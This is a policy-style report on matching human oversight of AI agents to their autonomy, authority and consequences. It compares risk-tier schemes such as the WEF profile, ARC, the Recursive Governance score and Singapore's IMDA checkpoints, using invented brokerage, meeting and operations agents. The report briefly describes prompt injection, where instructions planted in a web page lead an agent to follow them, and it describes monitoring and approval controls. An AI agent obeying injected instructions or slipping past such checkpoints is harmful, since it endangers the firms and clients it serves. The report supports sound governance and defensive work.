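# How much oversight an AI agent needs: matching supervision to autonomy, authority and consequence

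## What autonomy, authority and consequence mean for oversight

Oversight of AI agents means checking, limiting and, where necessary, stopping software that acts on an organisation's behalf. An organisation can require a person to approve every step an agent takes, or let the agent run and read a few logs at the end of the month. Close supervision takes staff time and loses much of the speed that made the agent attractive, while loose supervision lets mistakes through. Specialists disagree about how to choose. Some would classify each agent before launch, some would set rules for individual actions, and others would start from the law or the agent's track record. Some researchers also doubt that human reviewers catch enough errors for such schemes to work as planned.

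Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person or another program gives the agent a goal. The model picks a tool, such as a search engine, an email account or a database, and ordinary software runs it. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal is met or something else stops the loop.

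There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. This vagueness has practical effects. In a user study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when a person needed to take over from the agent.

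*AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide for companies produced with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a more usable test. A job probably suits an agent if someone can describe the goal and its limits but not the steps in between. Software that follows only steps scripted in advance is automation, however complicated it is.

### Three properties that vary separately

The same guide, published in May 2026, defines the terms that most schemes for setting oversight rely on. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent works out how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without a person directing it at the time. Authority is the set of permissions the organisation has granted the agent to read, write, execute, communicate or transact across systems and data. It includes permission to speak for the organisation and, if the organisation explicitly allows it, to make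 commitments that bind the organisation.

The guide uses "consequential events" to mean outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational impact, inside or outside the organisation. It also includes customer-facing interactions, so, read literally, it puts a chatbot's answer about opening hours in the same class as a wire transfer. It is more useful to treat consequence as a matter of degree that depends on how much harm an error could do, to whom, and how far anyone can undo it.

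*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scoring scheme for agents that companies build in-house, breaks harm down further. It separately scores "blast radius", which runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, reversibility, and data sensitivity. Scoring data sensitivity separately makes sense because an agent can do damage just by reading. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerages, Ruppert warns that agents working on sensitive data may unintentionally disclose or misuse it. An agent with read-only access to client accounts has narrow authority, but it can still cause serious harm if an answer reaches the wrong person.

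An agent can have a great deal of autonomy and almost no authority. Deep research agents, which Liu and colleagues give as their example of a self-directed system, search for material and write a report on it. Such an agent might plan for an hour, choose its own sources and abandon one line of enquiry for another, yet have permission only to read web pages and write up what it finds. Conversely, a payments agent may have permission to move money out of the company's accounts but stop for instructions before every step. Consequence can also change while autonomy and authority stay the same. An agent answering a client uses the same autonomy and authority to give a branch's opening hours as to give the deadline for moving a retirement account without a tax charge, but only a mistake about the deadline could cost the client thousands of dollars.

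Brokerages already decide how much authority to give an AI model separately from how much autonomy it has. In October, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that traders at that firm can connect AI platforms that submit orders without approval for each trade. The same month, EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) described a trial at Charles Schwab, another large US broker, that lets traders connect a model to its systems but bars the model from moving client funds, however freely it plans.

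Some researchers think full autonomy is too dangerous regardless of an agent's authority or the consequences of its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users cede more control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accept that full autonomy may carry more risk than benefit in most cases, but make an exception for closed environments such as simulations, where the agent cannot affect the outside world. They disagree over whether narrow authority and small consequences can make up for high autonomy, as they seem to for an agent confined to a simulation.

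### What the user does at each level

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale of autonomy for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and today's scales derive from it. Later researchers refined it, and the car industry adopted its own scale for self-driving vehicles.

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five levels with one agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

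1. Operator: the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report, and acts only when the user calls on it.
2. Collaborator: user and agent draw up the plan together and divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take control of the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no means of taking over.
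4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it cannot go on alone, for instance when it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action.
5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

An agent's capability does not determine its level of autonomy. Developers can keep a very capable agent's autonomy low by requiring it to consult its user before each action.

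The scale fits oversight decisions imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define autonomy purely by how far developers design the agent to run without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator therefore counts as highly autonomous if it works through calculations all day unsupervised. It would rank lower by the World Economic Forum's definition, since it sets few sub-goals of its own. A bigger problem is that the "user" is whoever made the request. When a bank's client chats with the bank's agent, the client is the user and may work closely with the agent, while the bank sees only a log the next day. The agent's autonomy level then reflects how much control the client has, but doesn't show how much the bank has.

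### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

Oversight is stronger when checks happen earlier and cover more of the agent's work. The weakest form in common use is after-the-fact sampling, in which someone reads perhaps one output in fifty. Full review covers every output, so it finds more problems, but only after the effects have begun. Under live monitoring, a person or program watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Prior approval holds an output or action until a person accepts it, and prohibition prevents the agent from taking the action at all.

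Prior approval is close to the strong end of this ranking, but "approver" is the second-most autonomous level in the scheme of Feng and colleagues. The two are consistent because the approver in their scheme signs off only a few listed actions, and the agent takes all other actions without approval. An agent that needs approval for every action would sit much lower on their scale.

Policy documents tend to use a different vocabulary. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends "human-on-the-loop" oversight for low-risk systems, meaning that a person monitors the system and intervenes when needed. For medium and high risk, it recommends "human-in-the-loop" oversight, where a person takes an active part in decisions. Under "human-in-command" oversight, people keep ultimate authority over the system even when it runs autonomously. The last two categories can overlap in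 practice. In the paper's clinical-trial examples of both, a researcher reviews what the AI system proposes before relying on it.

The ranking also assumes that a check can happen in time to stop the action. The World Economic Forum warns that agents may act faster than people can review. An agent can delete a database table before a person monitoring it live has finished reading the command, in which case the person can only review the deletion afterwards.

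Software can do the checking at several of these points. A fixed rule can block any email that contains an account number, which replaces prior approval for that one danger. The World Economic Forum recommends such rules for checkpoints at scale. A second model can monitor actions as they happen and pause the agent, or review the previous day's logs and send unusual entries to a person. Prohibitions are also more reliable when software enforces them. For example, withholding the password to the payments system is safer than instructing the agent not to use that system.

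### Three agents to compare

Three invented agents, each close to products that firms use or are trying out, show how differently these properties can combine.

The brokerage agent answers clients' questions about their accounts and the firm's products. It can search help pages and product documents, look up the account of the client who is asking, reply in the chat window and hand the conversation to staff. It cannot trade or move money. It handles balances, holdings and personal details, and it answers members of the public, who may act on what they read within minutes. The worst plausible error is a confident but wrong statement about a fee, a tax penalty or a product's risk that leads a client to move their savings. Showing one client another's account would be about as bad.

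Schwab has been moving in this direction during 2026. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in April that the firm planned an assistant to answer general questions and would test actions such as helping clients set beneficiaries. In May, Schwab (2026) announced a tool for retail investors that combines portfolio performance, market news and the firm's own research commentary. By November, its chief executive, Wurster (2026), was telling clients in *CEO's Note* about the launch of an assistant called Charley. A mistake in setting a beneficiary might come to light only after the client has died, even though the permission looks small.

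The meeting agent drafts meeting summaries. It reads the transcript and the calendar invitation, looks up earlier notes when the discussion refers to them, and sends a draft to everyone on the attendee list. If it ran the same steps every time, it would be plain automation by the World Economic Forum's test. The transcript may include salaries or an unannounced deal. The attendees can correct the summary because they were there. The worst plausible error is that the agent records a decision nobody made or assigns a task to the wrong person, and someone acts on the summary because they trust it over their own memory.

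The operations agent can edit code, run tests, release new versions and run commands that alter or delete records in the production system, the live one that customers use. It handles source code, passwords to other systems and customer records. Only a handful of engineers use it directly, but its mistakes affect everyone who uses the service. At worst, it deletes or silently corrupts a live database and the backups needed to restore it. Ruppert lists conversational agents and software development agents among the types that US brokerages are beginning to explore, so a single firm could easily run all three.

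### When a review is worth its cost

A simplified model, made for this report with invented figures, helps to compare them. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L the loss avoided by catching one. Reviewing one output then saves p × d × L on average, and is worthwhile when that exceeds the cost of the review.

| Output (invented figures) | p | d | L | Saving per review | Cost per review |
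|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 0.05 | 0.8 | $20 | $0.80 | $2 |
| Reply to a client | 0.02 | 0.6 | $500 | $6 | $3 |
| Production change | 0.005 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $500 | $50 |

Reviewing the operations agent is worth far more than reviewing the others because its errors cause such large losses, even though it makes the fewest errors and its reviewers miss the largest share of them. On these figures, reviewing summaries loses money even with a perfect reviewer, who would save $1 for every $2 spent. Reviewing client replies loses money if the reviewer catches fewer than 30 per cent of errors, and for production changes the threshold is 5 per cent. These thresholds matter because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch (d).

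The saving and the cost also depend on the form of oversight. After-the-fact review can avoid only the part of the loss that someone can still undo. If checking replies a day late halves L to $250, the saving falls to $3, the same as the cost of the check. For a deleted database with no backup, L after the fact is close to zero. Automated checks can lower the cost of checking. A rule that catches only one summary error in ten saves 10 cents per summary, so it is well worth running if it costs a cent.

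Reviewing only one summary in ten cuts the saving and the cost by the same proportion, so if reviewing every summary costs more than it saves, reviewing a sample does too. Sampling is still useful because the organisation can't know p without it, a benefit the formula leaves out.

The formula also leaves out legal duties. Ruppert points out that FINRA's rules still apply when firms use generative AI, and a firm cannot drop a legally required review because the result is negative. Harm to outsiders is also easy to miss. A brokerage that calculates L from its own books will count refunds and the time spent on complaints, but not money lost by a client who never complained.

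The calculation is least reliable for rare disasters. In the invented example, ordinary errors by the operations agent cost an average of $1,000 per change before any review. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss would add another $1,000, but few firms have records that could distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. Using an average also assumes that the firm could earn back the loss over the next million changes, even if the loss would bankrupt it.

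## The view that each deployment should be classified before launch

A deployment is one agent set up for one job, with its own tools, data and users. Supporters of classification want organisations to place every deployment in a risk tier before launch and use that tier to set the minimum oversight the agent needs. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a simple three-by-three grid that rates how much the AI system influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A system that largely determines who gets a bank loan rates high on both, so a loan officer must make the final decision. An appointment scheduler rates medium for influence and low for consequence, so staff only need to monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

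Classification is attractive mainly because large organisations run many agents. If each team sets its own rules, one manager may require approval for every meeting summary while another lets an agent change live databases unsupervised. Shared tiers let a risk committee compare the two agents and see that the riskier one has less oversight.

Classification also forces people to take responsibility. The World Economic Forum wants a named owner for each of five jobs: defining the agent's role, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising consequential events and approving material changes. Without names, the engineers can assume that the compliance team accepted the risk, while the compliance team assumes that the engineers removed it. Records of the owners also let an auditor see who agreed to what and on what evidence. The same records help when agents share a model, since a flaw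 in that model can affect all of them at once and the firm needs to know which agents use it.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an organisation should not give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for, however capable the agent is.

### The World Economic Forum's profile

The Forum's playbook is built around a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which states what an agent may do in one particular workflow. It has seven sections:

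- A, identity and scope: the agent's purpose, its limits and the person who owns the deployment.
- B, operating context: the workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions.
- C, authority and consequential events: what the agent may do freely, what it may do only under conditions, and what it may never do.
- D, controls and enforcement: the technical means of holding the agent to section C, such as access permissions and a way to shut it down.
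- E, evaluation evidence and promotion gates: the tests that the agent's risk tier requires before launch, and the evidence it needs before it gets more freedom.
- F, monitoring, incidents and change log: what has happened since launch, and every material change to the agent.
- G, sign-offs and re-authorisation: who approved the launch, when they will look at it again, and what would trigger an earlier review.

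The team fills these in over three phases. While designing the agent, it completes A to C and plans D and E. The deployment owner and the risk owner must approve this draft before the next phase begins. The team then builds the controls, tests the agent in a copy of the live environment where it can't do irreversible damage, switches on monitoring and collects the final signatures. After launch, the team keeps the profile up to date.

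Section C includes a register of consequential events with six entries for each action. The examples below are invented.

| Entry | Brokerage agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tell a client how a withdrawal is taxed | Delete customer records |
| Reason it matters | The client may lose money by relying on a mistake | Users may lose their data |
| Reversibility | None once the client has withdrawn the money | Partial, from last night's backup |
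| Checkpoint | A rule that allows only pre-approved wording | Approval before the command runs |
| Approver | Compliance officer, who approves the wording | Engineer on call |
| Escalation path | Licensed adviser, then head of compliance | Database lead, then head of engineering |

The tier sets the minimum oversight for the whole deployment. The Forum doesn't rely on the tier alone, because the register also attaches some oversight to individual actions.

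The Forum wants the team to specify the agent's architecture before anyone settles the final tier. This includes the tools the agent can reach, what it remembers between sessions, how decisions pass through the system and where the agent has to stop. The Forum's reason is that these features often create more of the risk than the model does. A model that can read a database belongs in a different tier from the same model with permission to delete it, so nobody can choose the right tier until the design exists.

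*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has the team confirm the risk tier while specifying the task, before choosing the architecture. This helps because a team that learns late that its agent belongs in the top tier may have spent months on a design it can't launch. Setting a provisional tier based on the task, then a final one based on the finished design, would avoid this problem while still accounting for the architecture.

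The Forum also requires a separate profile for each workflow, even when the agent is the same. Suppose the brokerage first gives its question-answering agent to call-centre staff and later puts it on the website. The model and tools are the same, but in the call centre a trained employee reads each answer before the client hears it, while on the website the client gets it directly. A single profile would be either too strict for the call centre or too loose for the website.

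There is some evidence that narrow descriptions make classification easier. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company as they classified AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. In the sessions the researchers observed, people answered more confidently when the system's purpose and users were clear. They often struggled with systems that had many functions or whose features were still undecided.

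The playbook tells organisations to map agents onto the risk categories they already use, but doesn't say how to calculate the tier. Using existing categories suits the organisations' existing committees, but a "medium" agent at one firm may not be comparable to a "medium" agent at another. The playbook's only ready-made scale ranks deployments by the boundaries they cross: inside one organisation, between organisations on a shared platform, or across several platforms. All three example agents run inside one firm's systems, so they would all get the lowest level.

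### Two ways to calculate a tier

In the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. Three are blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. Another five cover how closely people supervise the agent, how widely its decisions reach, whether its errors can build on each other, what actions it can take and how many systems it touches. The last four are long-term memory, control over other agents, the harm from combining pieces of data, and the routes by which data can leave.

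An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or has full autonomy, the "observer" level in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Otherwise, it goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and Tier 1 if it scores 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues also compare the average score with a threshold of 1.5, but this never changes the tier. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and if any score is higher, that score already determines the tier.

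This rule is meant to stop eleven harmless features from cancelling out a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues' example of a decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it lands in Tier 3 because such systems may handle regulated data. The drawback is that agents crowd into the upper tiers. Of the seven typical agents Liu and colleagues score, four land in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code lands in Tier 2. The meeting agent could reach Tier 3 if an assessor counts its access to earlier notes as long-term memory. It would then face the same class of controls as the operations agent, including third-party validation and possibly board approval.

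Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a numerical score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, scored from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets a 1. An agent that makes recommendations to a person with the power to act on them gets a 5, and an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets a 10. The business owner chooses the number and the chief risk officer countersigns it.

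A is autonomy, rated from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily. At 4, the agent escalates only exceptions, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

T is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A read-only tool counts 0.5 for internal data and 1 for outside data. A tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes counts 5. The cap stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 under their formula but would score 32 if they simply added the tool weights to I × A.

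The highest possible score is 38. Tier 1, the top tier, starts at 28.5, and Tier 2 starts at 15.2.

### The three agents scored

The inputs below are illustrative judgements, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Agent | I | A | T | Calculation | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage | 5 | 4 | 9.0 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 9.0 | 15.6 | 2 |
| Meeting | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.5 | 8.6 | 3 (lowest) |
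| Operations | 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 12.5 | 29.0 | 1 (highest) |

The brokerage agent has three read-only tools (1.5 in total), a reversible hand-off to staff (2.5) and the ability to send replies (5). The meeting agent also has three read-only tools and can send its draft to the attendees. The operations agent has three tools that make reversible changes (editing code, running tests and releasing new versions) and can also delete records irreversibly.

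The order is sensible, but the brokerage agent only just reaches the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj define no tool class for sending messages. The table counts a reply as irreversible because nobody can take it back after a client has acted on it. An assessor could instead count it as reversible because staff can send a correction. The score would then fall to 14.6, putting the agent in the lowest tier.

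Autonomy affects the score most for the two riskier agents. One step of autonomy changes the operations agent's score by 6 points and the brokerage agent's by 3, while one step of impact changes either score by 2.4. An extra irreversible tool adds 2 points. Impact matters more for the meeting agent, whose score changes by 3 points per step of impact and 1.2 per step of autonomy. That agent would stay in the lowest tier at any impact rating below 5.

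### Where data and people enter the score

ARC treats data sensitivity as a separate dimension, so access to regulated data is enough to put an agent in the top tier. It accounts for the people affected through blast radius, which measures how many people an error could reach but not how badly it could hurt each of them. If a wrong answer cost one retired client their savings, the blast radius could be scored as 1, because the error affects one user, or as 3, because the agent serves the public.

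Liu and colleagues' own examples show how much room their rubric leaves for interpretation. They give knowledge assistants, a group that includes customer-facing agents, a blast radius of 1, although public-facing systems score 3 under the rubric. They give agents that execute payments and purchases an action authority of 1, although full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Applying the rubric literally would move the payment agents, and any customer-facing assistant, from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

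Narayanan and Nagaraj's score has no separate input for how sensitive the data is or how many people are affected. The brokerage agent's access to client accounts adds 0.2 points to its score, the same as its access to the help pages. Sensitive data affects the score only if the business owner raises the impact rating because of it, and the definition of impact mentions financial and operational harm but not privacy. The number of people affected also counts only if the owner considers it when choosing that rating.

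The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire for automated government decisions. Questions about data account for up to 55 of the 169 points in its raw score, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact.

### Multiplying ratings

Impact and autonomy ratings are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. An autonomy rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2, but it does not mean twice as much autonomy. Researchers in other fields have criticised formulas that ignore this. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that multiplying ordinal ratings lacks formal validity and can distort priorities, particularly when a severe harm is unlikely.

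When impact is multiplied by autonomy, the numbers assigned to the autonomy levels can determine which agent scores higher. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2 scores 20, while one with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 5 scores 25. If the five autonomy levels are renumbered 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the levels stay in the same order and neither agent changes, but the first agent now scores 40 and the second 35.

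The basis for the component ratings can also be unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's scheme, which multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability to give a score from 1 to 64. The evaluators gave the scheme 0 per cent on whether its methodology was precisely defined, because they couldn't tell how the developer arrived at the individual ratings.

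Defenders can reply that organisations rarely have better numbers. *AI Harmonics* (2025) cites work on cyber and operational risk in which ordinal scales produced reproducible priorities when quantitative data were scarce. This is a reasonable defence of rough sorting, although reproducible priorities can still be wrong. ARC mostly avoids the problem because its tiers depend on the highest rating rather than on a product of ratings. But it assumes that a 3 for memory is as serious as a 3 for irreversibility, which is hard to believe.

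### When review lowers the score

A bigger problem with Narayanan and Nagaraj's score is that their autonomy scale measures how much human review the agent gets. If the firm responds to the operations agent's score of 29.0 by making an engineer approve every action, the agent's autonomy rating drops from 4 to 1 and its score drops to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 11.0, which is in the lowest tier. Its product of impact and autonomy (10 × 1) then equals that of the unsupervised meeting agent (2 × 5). The impact rating would probably fall as well, because the benchmark for a 10 assumes that no human confirms the action. If the firm requires approvals only in the top tier, the operations agent no longer needs them, but removing them returns it to the top tier.

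Narayanan and Nagaraj use their tiers to set testing and monitoring requirements rather than approvals, but the tests have the same weakness. Before launch, a top-tier agent must withstand malicious prompts, pass boundary tests on its tools and produce at least 500 samples of its reasoning. The lowest tier requires only checks on the distribution of outputs. An operations agent with an approver would therefore not be tested against malicious prompts, even though a tired engineer might approve a command that a malicious prompt produced.

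ARC also scores autonomy by the amount of supervision. The effect is smaller there, because the operations agent's irreversible actions would keep it in the top tier whatever its autonomy score. The World Economic Forum's sequence is similarly circular, because it counts checkpoints among the features that shape an agent's risk and then uses the risk tier to decide the minimum checkpoints.

The best reply is to score the risk before controls and keep that score separate from the risk that remains after them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) does this for attacks on a protocol that lets agents make payments. Its formula has a separate multiplier for protective measures, which the researchers set to 1, meaning no protection, when they rank the attacks. Canada's tool limits the credit for protective measures. An agency gets 15 per cent off its raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available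 mitigation points, and no reduction otherwise. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload, a mitigation score of 29 earned no reduction, so the score stayed at 30. By comparison, adding an approver cut the operations agent's score by 62 per cent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula needs only a small change to work this way. The first calculation would give every agent an autonomy rating of 5, as though nobody were reviewing it. The brokerage agent then scores 18.6, the meeting agent 8.6 and the operations agent 35.0. Their tiers are the same as before, but adding review no longer changes them. The risk owner can then use a second score, which includes the controls, to help judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. However, the fixed rating hides the difference between an agent that plans its own work and one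 that follows narrow instructions. Rating the agent's freedom to plan, rather than the amount of review, would restore that difference without letting review change the tier.

### Keeping a tier up to date

A tier describes the agent as it was when someone scored it. Suppose the brokerage later lets its agent change the beneficiary on a client's account. Even if the assessor counts the new tool as irreversible, the score rises only from 15.6 to 17.6 and the tier stays the same. Connecting the meeting agent to personnel files would add 0.2 points. The owner therefore has to reconsider the impact rating as well as update the list of tools. Under ARC, however, access to regulated data would move the meeting agent straight to the top tier.

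Supporters of classification accept that a single assessment isn't enough. Liu and colleagues call ARC a static snapshot and tell users to repeat it when the agent's abilities, tools or setting change. The Forum requires a new authorisation after changes in scope, tools, authority or context, and after incidents or signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting. Its profile also states in advance what would take the agent outside its intended use, so that a team can't gradually widen the job without approval.

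These rules work only if someone notices the change. A supplier can update the underlying model without the firm doing anything, and an employee can alter an agent's purpose by editing its instructions. Narayanan and Nagaraj want software to scan the agent's configuration whenever someone edits it, and to check whether the supplier has released a new model version. If there is a new version, the firm would suspend the agent until it passes its tests again. This is thorough, but a firm whose supplier updates models often would face frequent interruptions and might be tempted to call some changes immaterial.

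They also keep an agent's tier separate from its current status. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent failed its test and the system blocked the six others that relied on its work, directly or through another agent. Their tiers didn't change, because the failure made them temporarily untrustworthy without making their jobs more dangerous.

### Whether assessors agree

One of the main reasons to use tiers is to make decisions comparable, so it matters whether two people would put the same agent in the same tier. Liu and colleagues admit that users may interpret their rubric differently. No one appears to have published a test in which several people classify the same deployments under ARC or the *Recursive Governance* score. Evidence from related tasks is mixed.

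*Beyond the Mandate* reports the most encouraging result. Eight people independently rated attacks from a set of 25, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3 per cent of the time. However, the raters had practised on two examples, and the researchers had already specified the system design for each attack. Someone classifying a deployment must often first find out what the agent can reach.

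In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60 per cent of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 per cent. Under ARC, a one-level difference between a 2 and a 3 on a single dimension can move the whole deployment to the top tier.

Cybersecurity has used this kind of scoring for longer. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users of a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities and found that they rated several common types inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 per cent of this group changed their severity ratings. Even so, 80 per cent of respondents to the main survey considered the system useful.

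Some of the disagreement may come from differences in evidence rather than judgement. *AgentStripes* (2026) tested a scheme that rates agents' maturity rather than their risk. The overall level matched in all 8 cases when only the judging panel changed, but in only 11 of 22 when the evidence file changed too. The samples are small, but they suggest that assessors should work from the same completed profile. When an agent is as close to a cut-off as the brokerage agent, a firm could have two people score it separately and use the stricter tier if they disagree.

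## The view that oversight should attach to single actions

Even when every assessor agrees on an agent's tier, the same level of oversight applies to everything the agent does. Within a minute, the operations agent may read a log file, email an engineer and delete a customer record. Someone has to approve reading the log if the tier requires approval for every action, but if it requires only a daily review of the logs, nobody notices the deletion until the record is gone.

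Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls while fixing a fault. Of these, 190 only read data, nine edit a test copy and one changes the live database. At 30 seconds per approval, an engineer who checked every call would spend 100 minutes, but only half a minute of that on the call that could do lasting damage. Supporters of action-level oversight would let the other 199 calls go ahead without approval and have the engineer review the database change carefully.

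Another argument for this view is that more is known when an action is about to happen. Before launch, an assessor knows only that an agent can make payments. Just before a payment, a checker can see the amount and the recipient, and can treat $20 to a regular supplier differently from $20,000 to a new one.

### Singapore's risk factors and checkpoints

Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an organisation first judges the risk of the planned use, then picks out the actions that need a person's approval. IMDA, a government agency, launched the framework in January and published version 1.5 in May, according to the law firm summary Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

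IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. It lists factors for each but gives no formula for combining them. The examples here are shortened versions of IMDA's.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: use | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Impact: sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
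| Impact: outside systems | Uses internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Impact: scope of actions | Reads, with a few set tools | Writes, or can operate a whole computer |
| Impact: reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood: autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Likelihood: task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
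| Likelihood: outside exposure | Reads a trusted internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| Likelihood: supplier | Built in-house, fully visible | Bought from a vendor that discloses little |
| Likelihood: system complexity | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that interact |

Outside systems appear under both headings because a connection can carry data out and bring hostile instructions in. In a technique known as prompt injection, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page and get the agent to follow them.

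IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications.
- Unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
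- Actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a set amount.

The checkpoint for unusual actions covers a gap in the others, since an ordinary type of action can be dangerous in a particular case. The entry for communications is so broad that, read literally, it would require approval for every answer from the brokerage agent and every emailed meeting summary. IMDA offers these checkpoints as examples, so a firm can require approval for a different set of actions.

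IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. Otherwise, an action that nobody thought to list would go ahead unchecked.

The guidance is still changing. In October 2026, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents. A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026), the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

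### How Dayos sorts its IT requests

IMDA's clearest example comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

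| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status queries | Resolve the request without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
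| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In Tier 1 the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request accepts it or pushes back until the problem is solved. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. In Tier 2 the agent can check logs and query connected systems freely but needs the engineer's approval for the step that changes something. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

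The switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos gives no error rates or audit findings, so the case is better evidence that the scheme is practical than that it is safe.

It is debatable whether password resets should be classed as reversible. An engineer can reset the password again, but if an impostor asked for the first reset, the impostor will also be the one confirming it, and may have two weeks to read the victim's email before the next audit, which nobody can undo. Anyone who sorts actions by reversibility needs to consider whether the consequences can be reversed as well as the action itself.

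### Four tiers for actions

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes a more general scheme, with oversight tiers based on an action's stakes and reversibility, so a single agent can move between tiers several times during one task.

| Tier | Oversight | Customer service example | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Auto | Log the action and audit periodically | Look up an order | Read the code |
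| T2: Notify | Tell the user at once and leave time to revoke | Send a templated reply | Propose a code change |
| T3: Approve | Get a person's approval first | Issue a refund | Merge the change into the main code |
| T4: Forbid | Prohibit, or require several people to authorise | Modify a legal agreement | Release to production (T3 or T4) |

These are defaults, and context can change them. Sending an email might be T1 in a test environment but T3 from an executive's account. Bahidika expects each organisation to define and document its own measures of stakes, such as the money at risk or the number of outsiders affected.

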